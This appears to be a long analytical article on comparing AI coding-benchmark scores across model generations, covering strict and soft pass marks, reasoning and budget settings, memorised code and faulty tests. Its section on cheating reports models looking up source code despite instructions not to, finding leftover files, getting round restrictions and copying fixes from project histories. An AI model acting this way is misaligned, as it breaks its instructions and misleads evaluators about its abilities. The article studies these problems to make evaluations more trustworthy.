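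Strict metrics can exaggerate progress, but soft ones, such as the average share of tests passed, can hide it. The Decoder reports that models that fail to rebuild a MirrorCode program completely still typically pass 90% or more of its tests. If every failed attempt passed exactly 90%, Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate of 56% would become an average of 95.6% of tests passed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 32% would become 93.2%. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 2.4, and the gain over the previous year's leading models would shrink from 26 points to 2.6.

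### One test short on gotree

MirrorCode's phylogenetic toolkit, gotree, is a useful case for judging whether a 100% pass mark is too strict. The best rebuilds failed only one of 2,001 tests, which covers an edge case in a niche command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI considers these rebuilds near-perfect and says they cover essentially all of the functionality in scope.

For a biologist who never uses date annotations, the rebuilt gotree would be as good as the original, so Epoch AI's judgment is easy to defend. Epoch AI knows which test failed and could decide that it was unimportant, but such judgments can distort a comparison between models. If Epoch AI excused a new model's near misses but not an old model's, it would raise the new model's score without any difference in ability. Epoch AI keeps gotree unsolved in its strict count and explains the near miss in a footnote, which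 seems right. It is less careful in the main text of its overview page, where it says that Opus 4.7 "solved" gotree.

### Solved on average or solved at least once

MirrorCode's June results, including the developers' counts that Clark quotes, allow several different headlines about the same set of runs:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model's solve rate, every test passed | 56% |
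| Solved at least once by any model, every test passed | 17 of 25, or 68% |
| Any model has a run above 99% | 21 of 25, or 84% |

The top and bottom rows are 28 points apart, slightly more than the 26 points that leading models supposedly gained in a year. The models are the same in every row. Gotree is presumably one of the four programs added in the last row, because its best runs passed 99.95% of the tests.

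"Solved at least once" is a useful measure because a single perfect run proves that a task is feasible and that at least one current model can sometimes do it. But the count can never fall as the number of attempts grows, and it can rise even when the models are no better. If each run has a 20% chance of rebuilding a program perfectly, one run in each of MirrorCode's six languages gives a 74% chance of at least one success. If three equally good models each make those six attempts, the chance is 98%.

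This makes the measure unreliable for comparing generations. Developers often keep old results and add new models to the pool, so the number of programs solved by at least one model tends to rise even if each new model is only as good as the last. A fair comparison would give each generation the same number of models, languages and runs.

The average solve rate is closer to what a user would get from a single attempt. A user could pay for several attempts and keep the best, but would need some way of recognising it. MirrorCode's visible tests would help, but in ProgramBench the model and the user would have no tests unless they wrote their own.

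### Which figures to report together

For each model, a comparison should give the strict solve rate, the share of runs that reach one lower pass mark, and the average share of tests failed. The lower mark should be the same for every model and set before the results are known. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* (2026), a 50-task variant of ProgramBench, similarly reports resolved, almost resolved and mean reward side by side.

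The average is more informative as a share of tests failed than as a share passed. A fivefold reduction in errors, from 1.0% to 0.2% of tests failed, is harder to see when written as a rise from 99.0% to 99.8% passed. The number of tests per program belongs next to the average, because an error rate of 0.2% means one or two failures in a suite of 770 tests and about 29 in a suite of 14,645. A count of programs solved at least once can go on a separate line, with the number of models and runs it covers.

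A reader can usually tell from these figures together what kind of improvement a jump represents. If the strict solve rate rises steeply and the lower mark was already close to its ceiling, the new model is mostly finishing programs that the old one had nearly completed. If the lower mark rises a lot and the strict rate hardly moves, as ProgramBench's reported scores suggest for May to October 2026, the new model is nearly completing many more programs but still making a few mistakes in nearly all of them.

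## Giving each model a comparable amount of effort

On ProgramBench's leaderboard of 11 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved six tasks and GPT-5.5 almost resolved three when both ran on default settings. At the "xhigh" reasoning setting, Opus 4.7 almost resolved nine and GPT-5.5 almost resolved 27. The programs, tests and pass mark were the same, so the models' ranking depended on the reasoning setting, which headlines rarely mention.

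A model's score also depends on its scaffold, tools, reasoning setting and inference budget. Any of these can change when a company releases a new model, and the effect is easy to mistake for an improvement in the model itself.

### Reasoning settings

A reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it acts. GPT-5.5 has five levels, from "none" to "xhigh", and defaults to "medium", according to the coding-tool company Verdent.

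For their original paper, Yang and colleagues ran every model on its maker's default settings, and GPT-5.4 "almost resolved" none of the tasks. A week later, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported only the top "almost resolved" score, GPT-5.5's 13.5% at the xhigh setting. Anyone comparing those two figures would think a single release had taken OpenAI from 0 to 27 nearly complete programs.

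| Tasks almost resolved | Default | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 10 | 27 |

On default settings, the newer model gained three tasks. The other 24 came from the higher setting, where GPT-5.4 might have gained some as well. Someone would have to run the tests marked with question marks to find out. The gain of three also needs checking, because OpenAI picks the default for each release. If it raised the default between the two models, part of the gain came from that.

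Matching effort labels is better than ignoring them, but it isn't a complete solution. Lieret compared GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at xhigh and found GPT-5.5 significantly better on every metric, but each company defines its own levels. Anthropic's xhigh sits between "high" and "max", and SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, lists it as a new option that apparently arrived with Opus 4.7. If so, nobody can run Opus 4.6 at the same setting. The tokens or money a model used are a better guide to its effort than the setting's name.

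### Scaffolds and tools

Yang and colleagues chose a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in scores would mostly reflect the models. They also point out that commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code keep changing in ways outsiders can't see. A score from Claude Code in May may therefore be impossible to reproduce in October, even with the same model.

The evidence on how much a scaffold matters is mixed. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised METR for not testing models in the companies' own scaffolds. A correction later added to the post reports that METR had tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the post also criticises METR's very wide confidence intervals, and with intervals that wide, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

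Xiaomi's *MiMo Code* claims a much larger effect for one mode of the company's scaffold, in which the model drafts five possible next steps at each turn and picks the best. Xiaomi says this improves results by 10–20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models modify existing software. If that is a relative improvement, a model that solves 50% of tasks would solve 55% to 60% with this mode. A company that tested only its new model with such a mode would then add 5 to 10 points to its apparent progress. The mode also uses four to five times as many tokens, so changing the scaffold can also change the token budget.

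Tools can have the same effect. MirrorCode lets the model run the visible tests while it works. If a benchmark's developers added a tool like that between two releases, the same model could score higher.

### Limits on steps, time and tokens

On 28 July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit from 250 to 500 on SWE Atlas's Codebase QnA leaderboard, where models answer technical questions about existing software. The new limit applies to newer models, such as Meta's Muse Spark and GLM 5.2. Older models' scores presumably still come from runs with the lower limit, so newer models may have an advantage unrelated to ability.

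Counting the old runs that hit the step limit shows how large the advantage could be. If an older model ran out of steps on 12 of the leaderboard's 124 tasks, a higher limit could have raised its score by at most 9.7 percentage points, and probably by less, since some of those runs would have failed anyway.

The same check is useful for ProgramBench, which allowed 6 hours and 1,000 steps per run. Yang and colleagues report that only 34 runs (1.9%) ran out of time, but 29 of them were by Claude Opus 4.6. The time limit cut off 14.5% of Opus 4.6's runs and none of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.6 almost resolved five tasks and Opus 4.7 almost resolved six, so the older model would have come out ahead if two of its 29 unfinished programs had reached the 95% mark with more time. Those programs were probably among the harder ones, so this may be unlikely, but a lead of one task is too small to rule it out.

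Identical limits can also allow different amounts of work. One step may contain several commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, averaged 475 calls per task but used a median of 868 commands. Time limits have a similar problem because spending per hour varies between runs. MirrorCode's 19-day run cost $2,600, or about $5.70 an hour, while Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of gotree cost $251, or about $18 an hour. The seven days that MirrorCode's leaderboard allows would cost about $960 at the first rate and $3,000 at the second.

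### How much a larger budget helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how larger budgets affect successive generations of models. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. Every model had the same scaffold, prompts and token limits. The paper also uses existing results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. None of the seven involves rebuilding a program from scratch.

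In the main experiment, each model had ten runs at each task, each limited to 5 to 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark. The model could submit an answer and keep working, up to 999 times. After each submission, half of the runs showed the model whether the answer was correct (or its score, on the medical benchmark), while the other half showed only that the answer had been saved. A separate model ended the run if three submissions in a row were essentially the same. On the four benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, a run counted as a success if any submission was correct.

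| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (modifying software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
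| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 problems, so each accounts for 8.3 percentage points. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large.

The SWE-Bench Pro result suggests that Scale Labs' change may not matter much. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro correspond to about 16 million tokens, so they nearly doubled the same limit. Scale Labs also drew its software from that benchmark. But the tasks differ, and so do the models that received the higher limit.

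Software-rebuilding benchmarks are probably more sensitive to budget, because a full rebuild takes far longer than most modifications. McFadyen and colleagues cite MirrorCode's preliminary results as an example of strong gains from extra computing. They also found that six of their own models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit, as were all ten models on a set of hacking challenges.

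Newer models make better use of a large token budget. They solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis and solved them more consistently on five, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, while later models generally continued to gain from more tokens.

A small budget can therefore hide part of the progress between two models, and unequal budgets can exaggerate it. Take two invented models:

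| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 40% |
| Newer model | 40% | 65% |

The newer model leads by 10 points on the small budget and by 25 on the large one. Both comparisons are fair because the two models have the same budget in each. Comparing the older model's 30% on the small budget with the newer model's 65% on the large one gives a gap of 35 points, but the older model could have gained 10 of those points from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which would show both leads.

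### Why Opus 4.7 scored 56% on one benchmark and 0% on the other

Both benchmarks require every test to pass, but the conditions behind Opus 4.7's two scores differed in many other ways.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model can see | About two-thirds, with a tool to run them | None |
| Time limit | None in the paper, 7 days on the leaderboard | 6 hours |
| Other limit | 1 billion tokens on most tasks in the paper, 10 billion on the leaderboard | 1,000 steps |
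| Opus 4.7's spending | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Typical source of tests | Original test suites, real data and a language model | An AI agent that could read the source code |

Program size alone can't explain the gap. Half of ProgramBench's programs have 8,635 lines of code or fewer, and Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt none of them. On MirrorCode, it came within one test of rebuilding gotree, which has about 16,000 lines.

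A few unreasonable tests per program are probably not the explanation either. If they were the only obstacle, most of Opus 4.7's rebuilds would pass at least 95% of the tests, but only 3% did. How the tests were written may still matter, because an agent that has read the source code can test behaviours that a model without the code would not think to try.

The reasoning setting seems to have had only a modest effect. Epoch AI uses high reasoning effort on its leaderboard where a model offers it, whereas Opus 4.7 first ran on ProgramBench with default settings. Raising the model's reasoning effort to xhigh increased the number of "almost resolved" tasks from six to nine, but it still fully resolved none.

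This leaves the visible tests and the amount of work, which are hard to separate because seeing the tests can affect how long a model works. On MirrorCode, a model can see which tests it is still failing, so it has a reason to continue. On ProgramBench, it may stop because it has found nothing else to fix. ProgramBench had no cap on cost, so Opus 4.7's $3.81 reflects its own decision to stop. At the hourly rate of the gotree run, that would pay for about 13 minutes of work.

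To separate these causes, Epoch AI could run Opus 4.7 on MirrorCode without the visible tests, or Yang and colleagues could reveal some of ProgramBench's tests and keep everything else the same. Testing the budget alone would be expensive. Spending $251 on each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks would cost about $50,000 for one model, compared with the $762 spent on Opus 4.7's runs.

### Whether the models stopped too early

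Yang and colleagues argue that their limits did not hold the models back, because the model submitted its program voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. They add that the models never filled their context windows. They take the low scores as a sign of inadequate ability.

The limits rarely mattered, apart from Opus 4.6's timeouts. But a model that submits voluntarily may still have stopped too soon. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33 per task. It usually wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of runs it never modified an existing file, though few programmers would expect to reproduce a database or a compression tool without revising anything.

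GPT-5.5's results are good evidence that effort mattered even when limits did not. With the same scaffold and tests, its "almost resolved" count rose from 3 at the default effort setting to 27 at xhigh, so its default score evidently understated what it could do.

McFadyen and colleagues found something similar on SWE-Bench Pro. When their scaffold only acknowledged each submission and invited the model to continue, success rates rose by 12.7 points after the first submission. Telling the model whether its answer was correct produced a gain of 16.0 points, so most of the benefit came from continuing to work. The researchers gave credit for any correct submission, which could have inflated these gains, but models on this benchmark tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. MirrorCode's visible tests give much more information than "correct" or "incorrect", so they may help more.

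However, extra work does not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about seven times as much per ProgramBench task as Opus 4.7 and "almost resolved" fewer programs.

Whether early stopping should count against a model depends on how people use it. Someone who hands over a job and comes back later for the result will care that the model stopped after 16 calls, while someone who is watching can tell it to check its work and continue. If a new model scores higher mainly because it works for longer, the first user gets a real improvement, but the second could perhaps have got much of it by telling the old model to continue.

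### Equal tokens, equal money or the best setting

Giving both models the same number of tokens is the most direct way to test whether a newer model gets further with the same amount of work. This isn't perfectly fair, since one model may need more computing per token than another, and models may divide text into tokens differently. Even with the same limit, one model may use fewer tokens than the other. It is better to record success at several points during each run, for example after 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and compare the models at each point.

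Comparing models at equal cost shows buyers which one gets more done for a given sum, and the result can differ from a comparison at equal token counts. Verdent reports that GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, so the same money buys half as many tokens. But it also cites independent tests in which GPT-5.5's total cost was only about 20% higher, which implies that it used roughly 40% fewer tokens.

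Giving each model the same budget on MirrorCode would make OpenAI's progress look smaller and Anthropic's look larger. The Decoder reports that running the same tasks costs three times as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5, but only a third as much with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.1. The same budget would therefore buy three GPT-5 runs for every GPT-5.5 run, and three Opus 4.7 runs for every Opus 4.1 run.

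Suppose GPT-5 scored 30%, roughly what leading models scored a year earlier. If every run had an independent 30% chance of success, three runs would solve a program at least once 66% of the time, well above GPT-5.5's 44% from a single run. If GPT-5 could only ever solve the same 30% of programs, three runs would still solve 30%. The real figure is between 30% and 66%, probably closer to 30%, because some programs are much harder than others. GPT-5.5 may still be the better buy, but its 14-point lead overstates its advantage per dollar. Opus 4.7's gain over Opus 4.1 understates its advantage per dollar.

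Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability. If a company halved the price of an old model, the model would do better in an equal-money comparison without having improved. Anyone using this rule should give the date of the prices.

Running each model at its best setting shows what it can do for someone willing to pay. This rule is the most relevant for judging risks, because a well-funded attacker would not settle for the default. It requires putting as much effort into finding the old model's best setting as the new one's, but in practice companies and benchmark developers have more reason to try several settings on a new release. ProgramBench's leaderboard had three GPT-5.5 entries in its top ten and one GPT-5.4 entry.

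Under any of these rules, each model needs the same number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks, though the pattern is rough because they tested only six models. Many short attempts will therefore tend to produce a smaller gap between generations than one long attempt.

The best of the three methods for measuring progress in ability is to give each model the same number of tokens, at several budgets, and report the cost as well. Cost can show progress that the solve rate doesn't show. On ProgramBench, the number of tasks almost resolved rose by only one from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but the average cost per task fell from $11.38 to $3.81. Total spending per almost-resolved task fell from about $455 to about $127.

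## Checking for memorised code, cheating and faulty tests

Two models given the same tasks and token budget can earn their scores in different ways. A model may study how the target program behaves and write new code to match, reproduce the original source code from its training data, or cheat by bypassing the task. Faulty tests also distort scores by rejecting correct programs or accepting wrong ones.

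These faults often affect newer models more than older ones, so they don't always cancel out in a comparison. A newer model has usually trained on more recent data, which may include more copies of the target programs or the benchmark itself. It may also be better at finding shortcuts. A test that wrongly rejects correct programs lowers the newer model's score more, because the newer model completes hard tasks that an older model would have failed anyway.

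Some invented figures for a benchmark of 100 tasks:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs rebuilt honestly and correctly | 30 | 50 |
| Extra passes from memory or shortcuts | +1 | +8 |
| Correct programs that faulty tests reject | −2 | −6 |
| Published score | 29 | 52 |

The real improvement is 20 tasks and the published one is 23. The difference is only 3 tasks because two larger errors happen to partly offset each other. With the extra passes alone, the published improvement would have been 27 tasks, and with the faulty tests alone it would have been 16.

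### Memorised source code

MirrorCode and ProgramBench both use open-source programs, so the models' training data probably included much of the original code. Blocking internet access doesn't remove code a model has already memorised.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers trained small language models, with up to 344 million parameters, on web text containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model. Even one copy brought the models' prediction error below the minimum that the researchers had calculated for training on clean text. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. A newer model is often both larger and trained on more fresh data, so it is hard to predict whether contamination will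 raise its score more or less than an older model's.

The experiment also found that the length of a solution affects how well a model can reproduce it from memory. At 16,000 lines, gotree is far longer than a solution to a mathematics problem, so few models are likely to reproduce all of it. But a model could still benefit from having memorised the program's structure or how it handles an unusual case.

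Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs where Epoch AI found evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that memorisation did not dominate the results, but says it cannot rule out some contribution. It expects the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to codebases that no model has seen.

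The successes are more persuasive evidence than the failures, because famous programs tend to be both large and widely copied. A model could remember much of such a program, benefit greatly from it, and still fail to rebuild it. Comparing programs of similar size that did and did not pass the screen would be more informative. A comparison of generations also needs a separate screen for each model, since a newer model may have memorised a program that an older one had not.

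A screen that looks for matching text can also miss memorised code, because two pieces of code can do the same thing and look quite different. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) study whether a model can reproduce the logic of code from its training data without reproducing the wording. To separate this from ordinary skill, they compare a version of Olmo-3-32B trained on the target code with an earlier version that was not. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison with commercial models, whose training data is secret.

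Press (2026), one of ProgramBench's developers, argues that models cannot have memorised the answers because their first scores were close to 0%. This is good evidence that the models in the original paper could not recite whole programs. It is weaker evidence against partial memorisation, because a model could remember nine-tenths of a program and still score zero under a 100% pass mark. It also doesn't apply to later models, which may have trained on the benchmark after its release.

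The first ProgramBench task that any model solved was cmatrix, a small program that fills a terminal with falling characters in the style of the film *The Matrix*, according to the podcast BenchTalks. GPT-5.5's version is in Python, so it can't be a direct copy of the original C code, but it could be a translation of memorised code.

### MirrorCode's private programs

Later models cannot train on the tasks for MirrorCode's three private programs. But Epoch AI describes the benchmark's programs in general as open-source, so the code of these three may well be public too. If so, later models could still train on that code, even though the tests and the choice of programs are private.

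The leaderboard includes two of the three. If Claude Fable 5 had failed every run on both, it would have needed about 74% on the thirteen public programs to reach its reported 64% overall. A very large difference between its scores on the public programs and on these two could therefore go unnoticed in the overall score.

But two programs are too few to settle the question. If a model had a 64% chance of solving each program, it would fail both about 13% of the time by luck. A poor result on the private pair would justify a closer look at the public passes, while a good result would be only mildly reassuring.

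### What a change of language can reveal

A model that relies on remembered code should do best in the original program's language, where the code needs no translation. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows a rough check of this. Fable 5's reported scores of 64% in Go and 61% in Ada differ by only one or two runs.

A gap this small suggests that Fable 5 was not just reproducing memorised Go code. But a strong model could have memorised a program's logic and rewritten it in Ada. A large gap would also be ambiguous, since models have much less Ada in their training data and may be worse at writing it. Some of the original programs are also not written in Go. For example, qsv_select comes from a Rust toolkit, so a model could not copy it directly in either leaderboard language.

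The Go–Ada gap for each model is useful for comparing generations. Memorisation could explain why a newer model gained 30 points in Go and 5 in Ada, but verbatim recall would be a less likely explanation if it gained about the same in both.

On ProgramBench, the rule against using the original program's language was a more direct test for memorised code. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower under this rule, which fits a reliance on memorised code, but each GPT model scored 4.2% higher, which does not.

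Yang and colleagues' target programs came mostly from projects in Rust, Go, C or C++, with one in Java and one in Haskell, so Python was always allowed. The rule therefore made no difference to runs where the model would have chosen Python anyway. BenchTalks describes the GPT models as especially likely to use Python. If they had already used it for most tasks, the rule changed few of their runs, and some of the 4.2% may be ordinary variation between attempts.

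Opus's lower scores don't prove memorisation either. A programmer who normally picks Rust for a job may have good reasons to, and would do worse in another language even without having seen the original. Across all the models, Python's share of runs rose from 36% to 51% under the rule, so the experiment changed the mix of languages as well as whether they matched the original's.

A better experiment would assign the languages. Here is an invented example, with the average share of tests passed:

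| | Model must write Go | Model must write Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Original in Go | 70% | 60% |
| Original in Rust | 62% | 64% |

The two matching cells average 67% and the other two average 61%. This 6-point advantage cannot come from the model being better at Go or from the Go programs being easier, because each language and each group of programs appears once in each average. Running the experiment on an old and a new model would show whether the advantage had grown, but would not detect remembered logic that a model can use equally well in any language.

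### Cheating

Hidden tests and separate scoring are meant to keep shortcuts from raising the score, so that agents have no incentive to take them. Epoch AI also ran MirrorCode with agents it had explicitly told to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. This does not rule out cheating in scores from earlier versions of the scaffold.

Yang and colleagues developed their safeguards by trial and error. At first they built each target program and then had a model delete the source code from the same environment. The model often left files behind, which later models found. They now build the program in one environment and copy only the executable into another. They also tried allowing internet access and penalising cheating afterwards, but more capable models found ways around the instructions.

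To measure the problem, the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges from three companies' model families then read each run, and they flagged a task if at least five judges found a violation.

| Model | Average calls per task in the main experiment | Tasks flagged with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 475 | 36% |
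| Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 1% |

The three stronger models cheated on 20–36% of tasks, mostly by looking up source code. The models' cheating rates follow the same order as the number of calls each made in the main experiment, so models that work longer may come across more opportunities to cheat. Four models are too few to be sure, but if this is true, raising the inference budget between two releases could also increase cheating.

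These percentages are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the three models' tasks. For example, one changed vote would have reversed the decision on two of Sonnet 4.6's tasks. In one, the model read the source code of outside libraries that the target program used, which five judges called cheating and four did not. In the other, it read public documentation for the target program's code, which four called cheating and five did not.

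How evaluators score cheating can affect results more than any difference between models. METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, so the scoring rule for cheating affects Sol's result far more than it would an older model's.

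METR also believes that the wording of the prompt affects how often models cheat. If a benchmark's developers add a warning against cheating between two releases, the new scores may fall for that reason alone.

Some loopholes have little effect on solve rates. In SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in existing software, some models looked ahead in a project's history and copied the real fix. Yang and colleagues report that this happened in fewer than 1% of the 500 solutions in each of the 20 most recent submissions, so it would add less than one percentage point to a score. Copying looked more serious on the later SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped that benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from project histories.

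### Impossible tests and weak tests

A test can be impossible to pass if it requires something the model has no way of finding out. If 10% of tasks contain such a test, no model can score above 90% without cheating. An older model that would otherwise score 30% might lose 3 points, while a newer one that would otherwise score 90% might lose 9, so the measured gain would be 54 points instead of 60.

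A 100% pass mark makes faulty tests a much worse problem, because one bad test is enough to fail a program. If one test in 10,000 were impossible to pass, and these tests were spread at random, a ProgramBench task with the median 770 tests would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one. For the task with 14,645 tests, the chance would be 77%.

Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. In five tasks, the output could plausibly have depended on details such as how decimals are rounded, but none of the tests checked them. A critic on a forum disputes the first finding, claiming that the tests for seqtk, a bioinformatics tool, use two subcommands missing from the documentation given to the model. If the critic is right, the audit missed at least one task, and the other tasks should be checked again.

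Weak tests let incorrect programs pass. For example, a test that only checks whether a program runs without crashing will accept a program that does nothing useful. A common way to look for gaps in tests is to measure line coverage, the share of the original program's lines of code that run at least once during the tests. In a sample of 100 programs, ProgramBench's generated tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

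That comparison makes the generated tests look somewhat better than they are, because few of the projects' own tests exercise the whole program. Yang and colleagues therefore selected twelve projects that do have such tests. The generated tests had equal or better coverage on six. They fell more than ten points short on four, judging by the individual results in the paper, although Yang and colleagues count only two in the text. One of the four was FFmpeg, where the generated tests had 47% coverage and the project's own tests had 59%.

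Coverage also doesn't show whether a test checks the result. To check this, the researchers ran the tests on an obviously wrong dummy program. It passed 18.5% of the tests written without quality control and 3.7% of those written with it.

Quality control made the tests stricter, which lowered the scores of the four leading models tested by 20 to 30 percentage points without changing their ranking. A change that large could easily hide a generation of progress. If an old model scored 70% on the weaker tests and a new one scored 70% on the stricter tests, the new model would probably score 20 to 30 points higher than the old one on the same tests.

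Some weak tests may remain. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, written shortly after the paper came out, used cmatrix as its example of questionable generated tests. Cmatrix later became the first task a model solved. This may be because the program is small, but its tests are an obvious place to start checking.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

The best-documented examples of faulty tests come from two benchmarks for modifying existing software. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked for unfair tests in 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

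OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks on which a model had struggled, so it shouldn't be extended to all 500. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best score at the time. Slow progress that close to the maximum would be weak evidence of how much the models had improved.

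A model could exceed this ceiling, however, because memory can help it pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

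OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

That recommendation did not last either. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, a figure between two counts. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a group of software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both closely examined only the 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the rest.

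OpenAI develops models that compete on this benchmark, so an independent audit would be welcome. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, OpenAI's higher count, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With OpenAI's lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56.

Weak tests explain some of these passes, but probably not all. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, so at least 36 passes were on tasks with a different main fault, usually one that should have made them harder. The model may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered them or copied the real fix, and telling which would require the records of the runs.

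The broken tasks found in the audit cannot explain the whole rise in the best score, which was 417 tasks. Even if the older model had failed all 249 broken tasks and the newer one had passed them all, 168 tasks of the gain would remain. At least 23 of the 57 points therefore came from tasks that the engineers did not fault, though memory may have helped with some of those too.

### Checks to run before trusting a jump

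Reading the records of runs is slow, so it makes sense to start with the tasks that only the newer model solved, since these account for the jump in solve rate. Yang and colleagues have published complete records of ProgramBench runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, now requires a record of every successful attempt, and a pass that exploits a loophole scores zero.

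The sample doesn't have to be large. If a reader checks 30 passes at random and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all passes are suspect. With ten clean passes, the limit is about 26%. Because ProgramBench's judges often disagreed, the reader should write down what counts as cheating before starting and apply the same rule to both models.

Failures are also worth checking, especially near misses. If several models produce excellent rebuilds that all fail the same test, the test may be faulty.

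Private tasks give a second check if there are enough of them. In early results from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on 276 private ones from start-ups' unpublished code. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The private tasks may be harder, so neither drop proves that a model had memorised public code. The difference between the models is more informative because both attempted the same tasks. GPT-5 led by 0.4 points on the public tasks but trailed by 2.9 on the private ones. If a newer model leads an older one by 20 points on public tasks but only 5 on private tasks, the larger public lead needs an explanation.

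Scale Labs also keeps 858 tasks private, taken from open-source projects similar to those used for the public tasks. These private tasks would make a cleaner comparison, but Scale Labs does not plan to put the results on its public leaderboards.

Finally, developers should rescore old runs whenever they fix a test. Suppose an older model solved 20 of 200 tasks and a newer one solved 30. The developers then repair the tests for ten tasks that both models had failed. On rescoring, the older model's saved programs pass four of these tasks and the newer model's pass eight. The corrected scores are 12% and 19%, a gap of 7 points. Comparing the newer model's corrected 19% with the older model's uncorrected 10% would wrongly give a gap of 9 points.

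Rescoring takes little compute because the models don't have to write anything again. It works well for ProgramBench, where the models never see the tests. On MirrorCode, a model may have spent hours trying to satisfy a faulty visible test, so a fair correction could require a new run.

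## Linking scores when the benchmark has changed

Developers can rescore old runs after repairing a test, but not after replacing the tasks. If an older model scored 40% on one version of a benchmark and a newer model scores 45% on the next, the newer model may be slightly better, if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, or much better, if the new tasks are harder. To tell which, a reader needs to know how much harder the new tasks are.

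### Three measures of difficulty

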